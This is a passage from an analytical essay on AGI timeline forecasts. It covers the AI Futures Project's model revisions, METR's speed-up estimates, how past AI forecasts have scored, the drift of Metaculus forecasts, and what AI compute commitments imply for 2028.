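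In June 2025 a critic who writes as titotal published a long attack on the model, partly about the shape of its curve. In one version the curve reached infinity on a fixed date, so today's measurements hardly affected the forecast. For example, if the first doubling takes five months and each later one takes 10% less time, AI goes from a one-hour horizon to a month of work in 27 months. Starting from a one-second horizon, at which a program can do almost nothing, adds only 16 months. With steady five-month doublings, it would add almost five years.

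In December 2025 the group replaced the model. The new one has three stages:

1. AI takes over coding. The stage ends with an "Automated Coder", defined as AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using it.
2. AI develops research taste, meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. The stage ends with a "Superhuman AI Researcher", at which point human researchers are obsolete.
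3. AI improves itself, either quickly, or slowly if good ideas become harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them.

The new model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one. The AI Futures Project attributes this more to a change in the model than to new evidence. The new model assumed that AI would speed up research less before coding was fully automated. Lifland gave a 10% chance of an Automated Coder by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. Kokotajlo still felt intuitively that one was less than five years away, but he mostly deferred to the model.

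These medians have moved a great deal in both directions:

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2027 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Mid-2032 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Kokotajlo had already moved his forecast to mid-2028 in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives the August figures and also changes the method. In the December model, the date could move from 2028 to 2049 depending on a single setting, which controlled whether doublings of the time horizon get easier. Nobody could say which time horizon an Automated Coder needs either, so the group switched to a measure closer to what they wanted to predict, the speed-up that AI gives programmers.

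Their simplest version needs only three numbers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would make them 20 times as fast. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months from August 2026. That gives May 2028. The present speed-up sounds like something people could simply measure, but the available measurements disagree:

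| Present speed-up | Where it comes from | Date of Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 times | Low end of a METR study | Spring 2030 |
| 1.2 times | High end of the same study | Spring 2029 |
| 2 times | Kokotajlo's estimate | May 2028 |
| 4 times | Survey of Anthropic's staff | September 2027 |

METR thinks its figures are too low, because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees probably overestimate how much AI helps. A doubling time of ten months instead of five would matter more than most of these differences, and would move Kokotajlo's date to early 2030.

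The group also tried extrapolating AI companies' revenue. All three methods gave similar dates, which Lifland and colleagues found somewhat encouraging. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the methods differ only in how they estimate the effective compute that an Automated Coder requires and share the rest of the model.

### November 2026

Less than three months later, the forecasts moved to much earlier dates. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. In August, even Kokotajlo had given only a 50% chance of one before 2029. The update also gave a 35–65% chance that before 2028 there would be AI better than top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks, which would meet most definitions of AGI.

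The main cause was METR's investigation of Anthropic. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese summary of the forecast and the investigation, METR's central estimate was that Anthropic was progressing 1.9 times as fast as before. METR guessed that about 80% of the increase, or 0.7 of the extra 0.9, came from AI, so AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times as fast. In the group's reproduction of the path of *AI 2027*, progress reached that speed in April 2027, five months later than Anthropic apparently had.

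The public can check the 1.9 figure against a published curve, but other assumptions about how difficult the tests are give values from 1.1 to 2.9. The claim that AI caused 80% of the increase is a guess based largely on material that Anthropic redacted. If AI caused only half, the speed-up would be 1.45 rather than 1.7.

Lifland and colleagues used the 1.7 in several ways, and also extended other measures that don't depend on it:

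| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Existing model, keeping only simulations that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extending the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The February date deserves the least trust. The model runs thousands of simulated futures with different inputs, and the group discarded those whose speed-up in November 2026 didn't match METR's estimate. With the most aggressive author's inputs, the probability of a speed-up of 1.7 or more was less than 4%. The remaining simulations are therefore unusual, with AI typically having the research taste of a median human researcher by September. When the group also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the dates became later.

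A result that a model gave such a low probability can mean that the inputs, the model or the measurement was wrong. Discarding simulations corrects only the inputs. Lifland and colleagues also looked for errors in the model but reached no firm conclusions, and the simpler methods still pointed to 2027 or 2028.

Both large revisions came from changes to the group's estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research. In December 2025 the group reconsidered the estimate and lowered it, which made the forecast dates years later. In 2026 a critic at Second Thoughts noted that, by the group's own estimate, the speed-up was only 17% of what they had predicted for that point. By November, the group thought it was ahead of the prediction. The technology did improve quickly in 2026, but part of that change must be because nobody can measure the speed-up well, and a small error in measuring it produces a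 large error in the model's date.

Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, questions another input, the task lengths that forecasters derive from test scores. He finds that, at an 80% success rate, these are 33 to 41 times as long as the task lengths in OpenAI's and Google's figures on their own work. If that ratio stayed constant, performance on real work would lag test performance by only about five doublings, or 18 months at the recent pace. Naam argues that the gap is growing, which would make the delay longer.

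Karthik Tadepalli wrote an explanation of METR's report that largely supported its findings, but later became less comfortable with the conclusions people were drawing from them. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) suggests that more compute for experiments may explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. His more important objection is to the model's last step, from AI that excels at AI research to AI that excels at everything. Many people who expect AGI later think this step requires data from other fields, which may be slow to collect however good the researchers are. METR studied only AI research, so its report gives those people no reason to change their minds.

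That objection applies much more to the 35–65% forecast than to the forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He thinks the forecasters moved in the right direction, but that most of the evidence had been available for months before METR published its report.

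## How recent AI forecasts have scored

Nobody can score the forecasts of AGI in 2027 for at least another year, and forecasts for the 2050s will take far longer. But people have forecast smaller steps towards AGI, and many of those forecasts can now be scored.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022 to find out whether its 80 superforecasters and 89 experts could persuade each other, and whether people who forecast the next few years well also agree about the distant future. Hadshar describes four stages over four months, with incentives for accuracy and for written reasons that improved other people's forecasts. Participants last updated their forecasts on October 31, 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out.

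The arguing changed few minds, and the two groups' median chances of human extinction from AI still differed about eightfold at the end.

Of the 172 questions, 38 have now come due, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the results. On four questions about AI, the two groups gave these probabilities to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
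|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress, and the superforecasters did worse on every row. Each row favours the experts by between two and four to one. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1, but this is valid only if the results were independent. All four came from the same improvement in language models, so anyone who underrated those models in 2022 was likely to get all four wrong. The combined evidence is probably much closer in strength to that of a single row.

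The participants' other forecasts help to explain the error, because people who expect training budgets and algorithms to improve slowly will also expect low test scores. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares these forecasts with estimates by Epoch AI. The superforecasters expected spending on training to grow by 6% to 11% a year and the experts by 6% to 20%, while Epoch's range was 34% to 91%. At 11% a year, spending takes more than six years to double, and at 91% it takes about 13 months. The superforecasters also expected algorithms to become at most about 58% more efficient each year, but the actual figure was around 200%.

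Across all 38 questions, the experts and the superforecasters were almost equally accurate, partly because both were too optimistic about climate technology and the experts were more so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The AI experts may have understood something that the superforecasters missed, but the same pattern would appear if experts simply tend to expect fast progress in their own field, and progress was fast in AI but not in hydrogen.

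Individual forecasters failed to beat the simple rules of assuming that nothing will change or that the current trend will continue. The institute explains that many of the questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, where such rules do well. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but the median still didn't clearly beat a forecast that extended the current trend.

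### Eighteen months of AI progress

Benjamin Todd found the same error more recently. His *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) compared forecasts from several groups with the AI progress of the previous 18 months. Todd had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and he joined the LEAP panel that August, so he was also scoring himself.

| Forecast | Who made it | What happened |
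|---|---|---|
| 32% on FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) by the end of 2026 | Todd | 94% by September 2026 |
| 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro (programming contests) by the end of 2026 | Todd | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic at $90 billion of annualised revenue by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI helping with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025 | Most forecasters | 5.7% |

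Both of Todd's forecasts in the table were higher than most people's. He had not expected FrontierMath to reach 97% until 2030, but it was nearly solved more than three years before then.

He gives two reasons for his misses. First, AI progress had sped up in 2024, and since he couldn't tell whether that would last, he often forecast something halfway between the old pace and the new one. Second, he misjudged how test scores grow. A rise from 2% to 4% represents about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, not from 10% to 12%, so a model at 10% is only three doublings from 80%.

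According to Todd, superforecasters and the public were furthest off, while AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were the only group that was mostly too optimistic. As a rule of thumb, Todd says, what they predicted would happen in six months took six to 18. He calls this only a little too optimistic, which seems generous, since some predictions took three times as long as forecast. Still, the leaders' record is much better than many people expected. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* noted in 2025 that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of the leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. Those warnings remain unscored, and being roughly right about the next test or product doesn't show that the leaders are right about superintelligence.

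The largest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving an unsolved problem of the Millennium Prize kind was about 2054. AI solved one less than two years after the survey. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt predicted it in July 2025, and the AI sceptic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". Schmidt deserves some credit, but one correct prediction picked out afterwards doesn't show how often he is right.

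Forecasters were still underestimating AI progress in the spring of 2026, after a year of such surprises. The Forecasting Research Institute asked the LEAP panel how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours. Todd had predicted six hours, which still looked on track in October.

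### Which questions people ask

These scores depend on the choice of questions. Researchers usually write new tests that current AI does badly on, and companies then work hard to raise their scores. Forecasters predict the best score any model has achieved, which can rise but not fall. People who expect fast progress therefore have an advantage on these questions, though a good forecaster should allow for this. Many of the tests also cover mathematics and programming, where AI has improved unusually fast.

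Forecasts about the wider world have been more accurate. Todd and most other forecasters expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now, and they were right. The error in forecasts of AI's share of work tasks was also fairly small. A sceptic could reasonably reply to Todd that people underestimated how well AI would do on tests but judged its effect on the economy correctly.

Badly chosen tests can't explain all the underestimates. The main counterexample is revenue, which depends on customers and isn't designed by researchers to be beatable. In a survey of forecasts for 2025, people underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by a factor of about two. Even *AI 2027*, which most readers considered extreme, predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

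The scores also depend on the period. The tournament closed just before ChatGPT, and Todd's 18 months fall within an unusually fast stretch. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* covers an earlier period, scoring forecasts that 352 AI experts made in 2016 about when AI would reach certain milestones. As of 2023, the experts had dated six milestones too early and six too late. Only one result fell outside their 90% range: AI had not yet beaten people at the video game Angry Birds, which they had been 90% sure it would do by then. A calibrated group should expect about one such miss in twelve. So AI experts don't always underestimate progress, and someone who now adds a large correction to every expert forecast is assuming that the recent pace will continue to surprise people.

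### Forecasts that ran too fast

*AI 2027* is the best-documented case because it made many numerical predictions and its writers have graded them. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later revised to about 75%. At 65%, a development that the scenario placed a year away would take about 18 months.

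One of the scenario's worst misses was on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software. It predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but the score reached only 74.5%. People in the survey of forecasts for 2025 also overestimated progress on this test, predicting 88% for the end of the year when the result was 81%. The scenario predicted that OpenAI would be worth $500 billion four months earlier than it was, and overstated how much AI would speed up AI research. But it slightly underestimated OpenAI's revenue for 2025.

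Todd estimates that overall progress has run at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, and he counts the scenario among the most accurate forecasts. That seems fair, because where it predicted progress too early, it was mostly off by months, whereas AI researchers in 2024 were off by almost three decades on mathematics.

Individual predictions by famous people have done worse. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 of them, and by September 2026 it had settled five. The only hit was that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The four misses were:

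- Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, on AI making radiologists obsolete by 2021
- Elon Musk on AI being smarter than any human by the end of 2025
- Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, on AI agents joining the workforce in 2025
- Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, on AI writing 90% of code by 2025

The success rate of one in five is weak evidence about AI forecasts in general, because the site deliberately picks the loudest predictions and five cases are too few to support a percentage. The failed predictions were also wrong in different ways. Radiologists are still at work long after Hinton's date. Amodei seems to have been wrong mainly about the timing and how widely his prediction would apply, since by late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies.

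Companies can overestimate their own revenue even when outsiders underestimate the industry. In October, AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) relayed a TechCrunch report that OpenAI's revenue was $20 billion below earlier projections. Todd's median revenue forecast for the leading companies at the end of 2026, $225 billion, may also prove too high.

Predictions of collapse can also be premature. Luu's *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* examines a November 2024 talk in which Zitron, a widely cited sceptic, called Meta "kind of a dying company". Meta's revenue grew by 22% in 2025 and by 30% in the first half of 2026. Zitron said similar things about Google, whose parent company's revenue grew by 15% and 23% over the same periods.

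### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems might help forecast AI if people are bad at it. In September 2026, they took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest for people and machines that no AI system had won before (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, 2026). A month before the contest ended, bots held five of the top ten places, according to de Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). De Neufville, who works with a company that makes one of these systems, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

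A leaderboard with many entrants partly rewards luck, so a direct match between teams is a better test. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a match between ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots on Metaculus. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question. Two equally good teams would differ by at least that much about 94% of the time, so the result was effectively a tie. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by 20 points.

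Four of the ten professionals finished ahead of every individual bot. Averaging forecasts doesn't help if most of them are poor, and a team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by about 12 points.

It is much less clear that forecasting bots can forecast AI. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, calls AI a "forecasting anomaly" because the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated its progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year, shortly before OpenAI's agents solved one. Some of the experts Alexander mentions don't think forecasting AI poses a special problem. But if the bots learned from the same past as everyone else, they probably make the same mistakes, and consulting more bots won't correct them.

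The bots are also weaker at conditional forecasts, which matters for AGI because most timelines assume that no war, crash or deliberate halt intervenes. In a Forecasting Research Institute test about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. They have probably improved since, but the people Alexander spoke to still thought top superforecasters were better at conditional questions.

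The institute is testing AI on causal questions, such as whether a policy would change the outcome, using a clone of the strategy game Civilization. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes, which they can't do in the real world.

### Forecasts that keep moving

One way to check an AGI forecast before AGI arrives is to see whether the forecaster expects to raise or lower it. Suppose Ann gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving by 2035 but expects to say 40% next year. If she already expects the evidence to raise her forecast, she should raise it now. Her forecast today should equal the average of the forecasts she might make next year, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. A forecast of 30% would be consistent if she saw a 25% chance of a year of breakthroughs that would raise it to 60% and a 75% chance of an ordinary year that would lower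 it to 20%, since 0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 20% = 30%.

In this example Ann's forecast falls in three years out of four, so even a sound forecast can make a run of small moves in one direction. The size of the moves matters too. Suppose a calibrated forecaster starts at probability *p*. When the forecast later climbs to some higher value *q*, the event should happen a fraction *q* of the time. If the forecast reached *q* more often than *p*/*q*, the event would therefore happen more often than *p*. A calibrated forecaster who starts at 10% should reach 50% at most one time in five.

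This test applies to the probability of arrival by a fixed date, not to the median date. If a forecaster gives AGI the same chance of arriving each year, their median date is always the same number of years away, so it moves a year later for each year that passes without AGI.

The forecasts on Metaculus are the usual example of drift. In 2020 the median for the first general AI system was about 2070. The table shows later values from Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), with a rough estimate of the chance by the start of 2032, which comes from drawing straight lines between the published dates:

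| Time of forecast | 25% chance by | 50% chance by | 75% chance by | Chance by start of 2032 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | July 2027 | January 2032 | April 2043 | 50% |
| Early 2025 | October 2026 | April 2030 | April 2038 | 55% |
| October 2025 | October 2028 | June 2033 | June 2045 | 42% |
| Mid-2026 | March 2028 | November 2030 | October 2036 | 55% |

In late February 2026, the median forecast was still April 2033, according to Longterm Wiki's *When will the first general AI system be devised*. The latest available median, November 2030, was recorded around the middle of 2026, probably before OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem.

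Nearly all of the drift happened before the end of 2024. If forecasters in 2020 thought AGI equally likely in every year, a median of 2070 implies about a 15% chance by the start of 2032. A calibrated forecaster would go from 15% to 55% at most about 27% of the time, so the change is only weak evidence that they were too slow in 2020. If they gave only 5%, a calibrated forecaster would reach 55% at most about 9% of the time, and the evidence would be much stronger.

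Since late 2024 the Metaculus forecast has moved in both directions and ended up close to where it started. Kokotajlo's dates did the same, moving later in 2025 and earlier in 2026. A consistent shift toward earlier dates has not been visible in the Metaculus forecast for two years, so it is no longer a good reason to subtract a few years from the Metaculus date.

Forecasts can also swing too much. If a calibrated forecaster starts at *p*, the squares of all later moves, including the last one to 0 or 1, add up to *p*(1 − *p*) on average. For a forecaster who starts at 50%, that total is 0.25. The squares of the three moves in the table add up to only about 0.04, so the forecasters don't seem to be overreacting to news.

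Changes in the question wording and in who is forecasting make the comparison harder to interpret. The question in the table opened in August 2020. The Metaculus user Anthony (2020) had written an easier one that January. It was originally about "artificial general intelligence" and is now about "weakly general" AI, so an old headline about Metaculus and AGI may refer to either question. The number of people answering the harder question also grew from about 1,400 to 1,900 between late 2024 and mid-2026. Strictly, the test applies to a single forecaster, whereas a group's median can move when newcomers with different views join, even if nobody changes their mind.

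The median forecast for the easier question has instead moved later since 2023. In July 2023 it was January 2026, about 25 years earlier than the median in early 2020, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* (2023). It had moved to December 2026 by late 2024 and to September 2027 by mid-2026. January 2026 passed without a "yes", which counts slightly against the 2023 forecasters, though a median date should pass that way half the time. The question requires somebody to test the system and announce the result, so part of the delay may be that nobody has run all the tests.

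A forecast can also conflict with other forecasts from the same crowd. In mid-2026, Metaculus forecasters expected weakly general AI in September 2027 and superintelligence about 28 months after that. Together, those forecasts put superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the forecasters' date for the first general AI system. Medians don't add up exactly, and only 357 people answered the question about the gap. But the forecasters may also have imagined something different in each question, and if so, none of the three dates is a safe guide to AGI.

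### Whether short-range skill carries over

Most people who cite these scores want to know whose AGI date to believe, but the scores can help with that only if skill on one-year questions carries over to longer ones. The 2022 tournament offers little evidence that it does. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with their views on long-term risks, including AI, and found correlations close to zero.

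Accurate and inaccurate forecasters held similar views about the distant future, so their scores are no basis for preferring one view over another. Short-range skill may still be useful at long range, since nobody knows yet who is right about 2100. The tournament could also have missed a weak connection between accuracy and long-range views. With 169 people, a correlation has to be at least about 0.15 to be statistically significant, and 38 questions measure a person's skill only roughly.

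Following the same forecasters for longer would give better evidence. If skill carries over, those who did best on AI questions after one year should also do best after five and eight years, and should beat someone who just extends the trend. The questions would need to cover developments with separate causes, or a single surprise like ChatGPT would decide most of them. They would also need to cover jobs and the economy, because skill at predicting test scores may not extend to those.

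The next group of tournament questions resolves in 2030 and covers research spending, employment and the date of the first "advanced AI". One question asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by nine to one. Both groups expect that he won't, and that result would favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1, which is almost no evidence about which group to trust.

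## What decisions already taken reveal about the future

Track records don't show whose AGI date to believe, but past decisions are another kind of evidence. People have already made many decisions that fix part of the future years in advance.

The management writer Peter Drucker built a method of planning on this idea, although he was as hostile to long-range forecasting as Popper was. In *Long-Range Planning*, he told anyone who still believed in such forecasting to look at yesterday's headlines and ask which of them they could have predicted ten years earlier. He wanted managers to ask "What has already happened that will create the future?" instead of asking what is most likely to happen. In *The Daily Drucker*, he said that planning deals with "the futurity of present decisions", meaning the later consequences of what people decide now.

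Claremont Graduate University (2025) traces an early use of Drucker's phrase "the future that has already happened" to a book from 1964. A big change in society or the economy takes time to have its full effect, and Drucker advised people to spot the change early and make use of the delay. Forecasts of pupil numbers also rely on such a delay.

Drucker mostly had changes in population, knowledge and technology in mind, and Drucker and Maciariello (2011) recommend searching through such changes systematically. For AI, the method could have three steps:

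1. List the commitments that would be costly to reverse, such as signed leases, ordered chips and half-built data centres.
2. Work out what each one makes possible, and by when.
3. Write down what it leaves open, including how the people who made it could get out.

A company's announcement that it will build AGI by 2030 is one of Grunwald's "present futures". It doesn't belong on the list, because the company can drop the plan for free, whereas cancelling an order for chips costs money.

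### Three trillion dollars of commitments

By late October 2026, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending. Bloomberg's count, reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (Stanciuc, 2026), includes $1.3 trillion in future leases and $1.9 trillion in other orders. Alphabet had committed more than $1 trillion, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier.

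The total is a rough guide to AI spending. It combines orders due soon with leases of up to 30 years, each company reports its figures differently, and some of the money is unrelated to data centres.

Other counts of about $3 trillion cover different companies. 金融界's *9家科技巨头背后还有3万亿美元“隐藏账单”* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal analysis, gives that figure for nine companies' commitments that don't yet appear on their balance sheets, about five times their capital spending over the previous year. Morgan Stanley found roughly the same amount at seven companies, according to Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026). Adding these counts together would be a mistake, and even a single count can include the same thing twice. The Journal's nine companies include both Microsoft and Nvidia, so if Microsoft orders chips from Nvidia and Nvidia then orders the parts,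 the total may include both orders for one set of chips.

The same problem affects Anthropic's commitments, which are mostly for computing and infrastructure. They came to about $895 billion in a securities filing of November 2, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026), or about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Anthropic owns very little of the hardware it uses and rents the rest from cloud companies. When Anthropic promises to rent a data centre and a cloud company promises to equip it, both may be committing money to the same machines.

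Meta's Hyperion data centre in Louisiana shows that a company can commit to a project and still keep the option of leaving early. Funds managed by Blue Owl Capital own most of the data centre, and the joint venture sold about $27 billion of bonds to pay for construction. According to 金融界, Meta will rent it for four years from 2029 and can extend the lease to 20 years. If Meta leaves early, it has to compensate the bondholders for any losses. Meta considers this unlikely, so it has left the possible cost off its balance sheet.

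The building will probably exist in 2029, because investors have already put up the money. It is much less certain who will use it in 2034, and for what. Meta plans to rent out some of its computing power, so it could fill the building with other companies' work.

### From chips sold to compute in 2028

Money is a poor measure of compute because chips keep improving. In late 2025, a dollar spent on Nvidia's GB300 bought about 2.3 times as much computing power as one spent on its older H100 and H200 chips, according to data from Epoch AI. Epoch therefore also estimates how many chips are sold and converts them into H100-equivalents. A chip that can do twice as many basic operations per second as an H100 counts as two. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* warns that most of these estimates could be wrong by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction.

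The computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months, after growing about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before the next generation of chips. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* had put the doubling time of total capacity at seven months, so the growth of even a physical input is hard to estimate.

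These figures allow a rough estimate of the compute available at the end of 2028. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the world's AI chips at more than 15 million H100-equivalents at about the start of 2026. One nine-month doubling brings that to about 30 million by the end of September, when the total would be growing by about 7 million a quarter. That rate is plausible, because Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts third-quarter shipments of one family of chips, the TPUs that Broadcom supplies to Google, at 2 million.

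The end of 2028 is 27 months, or nine quarters, after September 2026. The result depends on what happens to sales in the meantime:

| Chip sales after September 2026 | Total by the end of 2028 (H100-equivalents) | Compared with September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Halve at once and stay there | 61 million | 2 times |
| Stay level | 92 million | 3 times |
| Double every 18 months | 140 million | 5 times |
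| Double every nine months | 240 million | 8 times |

The orders already placed make the outcome in the first row unlikely, though a war over Taiwan could bring it about. The second row looks like a sensible low estimate. The outcome in the last row depends on many decisions that nobody has taken yet.

Electricity gives a way to check this. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had about 103,000 H100-equivalents running on 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, and 1.74 million on 1.9 gigawatts two years later. That is a rise from about 0.5 million to 0.9 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt. If the same rate of improvement continues and holds everywhere, a gigawatt will support about 2.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2028. Level sales would then require about 42 gigawatts, and the fastest growth about 110.

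The largest AI data centre operating in September 2026, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, had about 0.95 gigawatts of computing equipment, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity* (2026). The last row of the table would therefore need the equivalent of more than a hundred such sites. A site of that size usually takes more than a year to build, so most of them would have to be under construction by late 2027. Counting the building sites then should give a good idea of which row is realistic. Hyperion would not add capacity to any row, since Meta's lease starts only in 2029.

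No single developer gets all this compute. OpenAI had about 12% of the total at the end of 2025. If it keeps that share and sales stay level, it will have about 11 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2028. According to Epoch AI, one million is enough for dozens of simultaneous training runs on the scale of GPT-4. But OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 to serve its users, and a company with more customers may have to devote a larger share to them.

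### What the chips leave open

More compute doesn't guarantee any particular ability. Sarma and colleagues rate compute trends among the most robust signals for AGI forecasters but describe compute as "necessary but not sufficient".

Comparing chips with algorithms shows the size of the gap. The review of Cotra's biological-anchors model found that algorithms had become about three times as efficient each year. Over 27 months, that pace multiplies effective compute by about 12, more than new chips contribute in any row of the table. Unlike chips, better algorithms cannot be ordered in advance for delivery in 2028. More chips probably help researchers find better algorithms by letting them run more experiments, but that link is uncertain.

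A list of decisions already taken can also miss important events. Drucker complained in *The important thing is to identify the “future that has already happened”* that futurists count the predictions that came true but never the important events they failed to predict. Someone who listed every order for chips in 2021 would have learned that AI companies would have more compute, but nothing about ChatGPT.

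The method supports a fairly confident forecast that AI developers will have several times as much compute in 2028 as in 2026. To derive a date for AGI from this, a forecaster still needs one of the trends or models that connect compute with ability.

### Whether investment is itself a forecast

The spending may also be evidence of what the spenders believe. Executives can see unreleased models, and their companies lose money if the executives are wrong. Sarma and colleagues call investment an "implicit forecast" and point out that no earlier AI boom came close to this scale. The most ambitious project of the 1980s boom, a database of common-sense knowledge called Cyc, received roughly $500 million over a decade. In 2025, large technology companies spent more than that on AI infrastructure every day.

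The spending mainly implies a forecast of revenue, though. Consultants at Bain estimated that AI companies would need about $2 trillion of revenue a year by 2030 to pay for the data centres, according to *Data-Center Buildout Goes Big*. By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together had revenue of $100 billion a year at their current rate. Even if they had to earn the whole $2 trillion themselves, they would need to roughly double their revenue every year until the end of 2030. That growth would be extraordinary, but $2 trillion is less than 2% of the world's output, and companies might earn it with AI well short of AGI.

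Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, doesn't need AGI to justify the spending either. The Next Web's *Big Tech holds nearly $2.4 trillion in spending commitments for AI* reports that he compared the spending to Amazon's early investment in its cloud business, which went on for years before demand caught up.

Companies may also spend out of fear of their rivals. "We're in a game of leapfrog now," the analyst Brent Thill told Fortune (2026). Suppose a company would waste $100 billion if it built data centres and AGI didn't arrive, but would lose $1 trillion if it didn't build them and a rival had AGI when it arrived. Building is the better bet if the chance of AGI is above about 9%. An outsider who sees the company build can therefore infer only that its managers put the chance above about 9%, or above some lower figure if the data centres would earn something without AGI.

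Sarma and colleagues add that the companies with the largest investments often also make the boldest claims about timelines. These companies' forecasts help to justify their spending, and people then cite the spending as support for the forecasts, so the two are not independent evidence.

Shareholders are less enthusiastic than managers. Because of the spending, Alphabet and Meta are paying out more cash than their businesses bring in. Jowi Morales of Tom's Hardware reports that Alphabet's share price dropped when it announced this. Gartner, a research firm, has warned that much of the investment may never pay off.

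In late November 2026, the Bank of England described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026). Financing is circular when a supplier funds its customer. For example, a chip maker might invest $10 billion in an AI company, which spends it on the chip maker's chips. The chip maker then reports $10 billion of new orders, although nobody outside the two companies has shown any demand for AI. The Bank was worried about financial stability, but circular deals can also mislead forecasters by making it look as if more companies have independently concluded that AI is worth the investment than actually have.

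Investors can be right about a technology and badly wrong about its timing. In the late 1990s, telecommunications companies laid far more optical fibre than was needed at the time, and many of them went bankrupt. Internet traffic later grew enough to use the fibre. A forecaster who had treated that investment as a prediction would have been right to expect demand to grow, but would have expected it too soon. The same mistake would be serious in an AGI timeline, because its purpose is to predict a date.

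### What interest rates suggest

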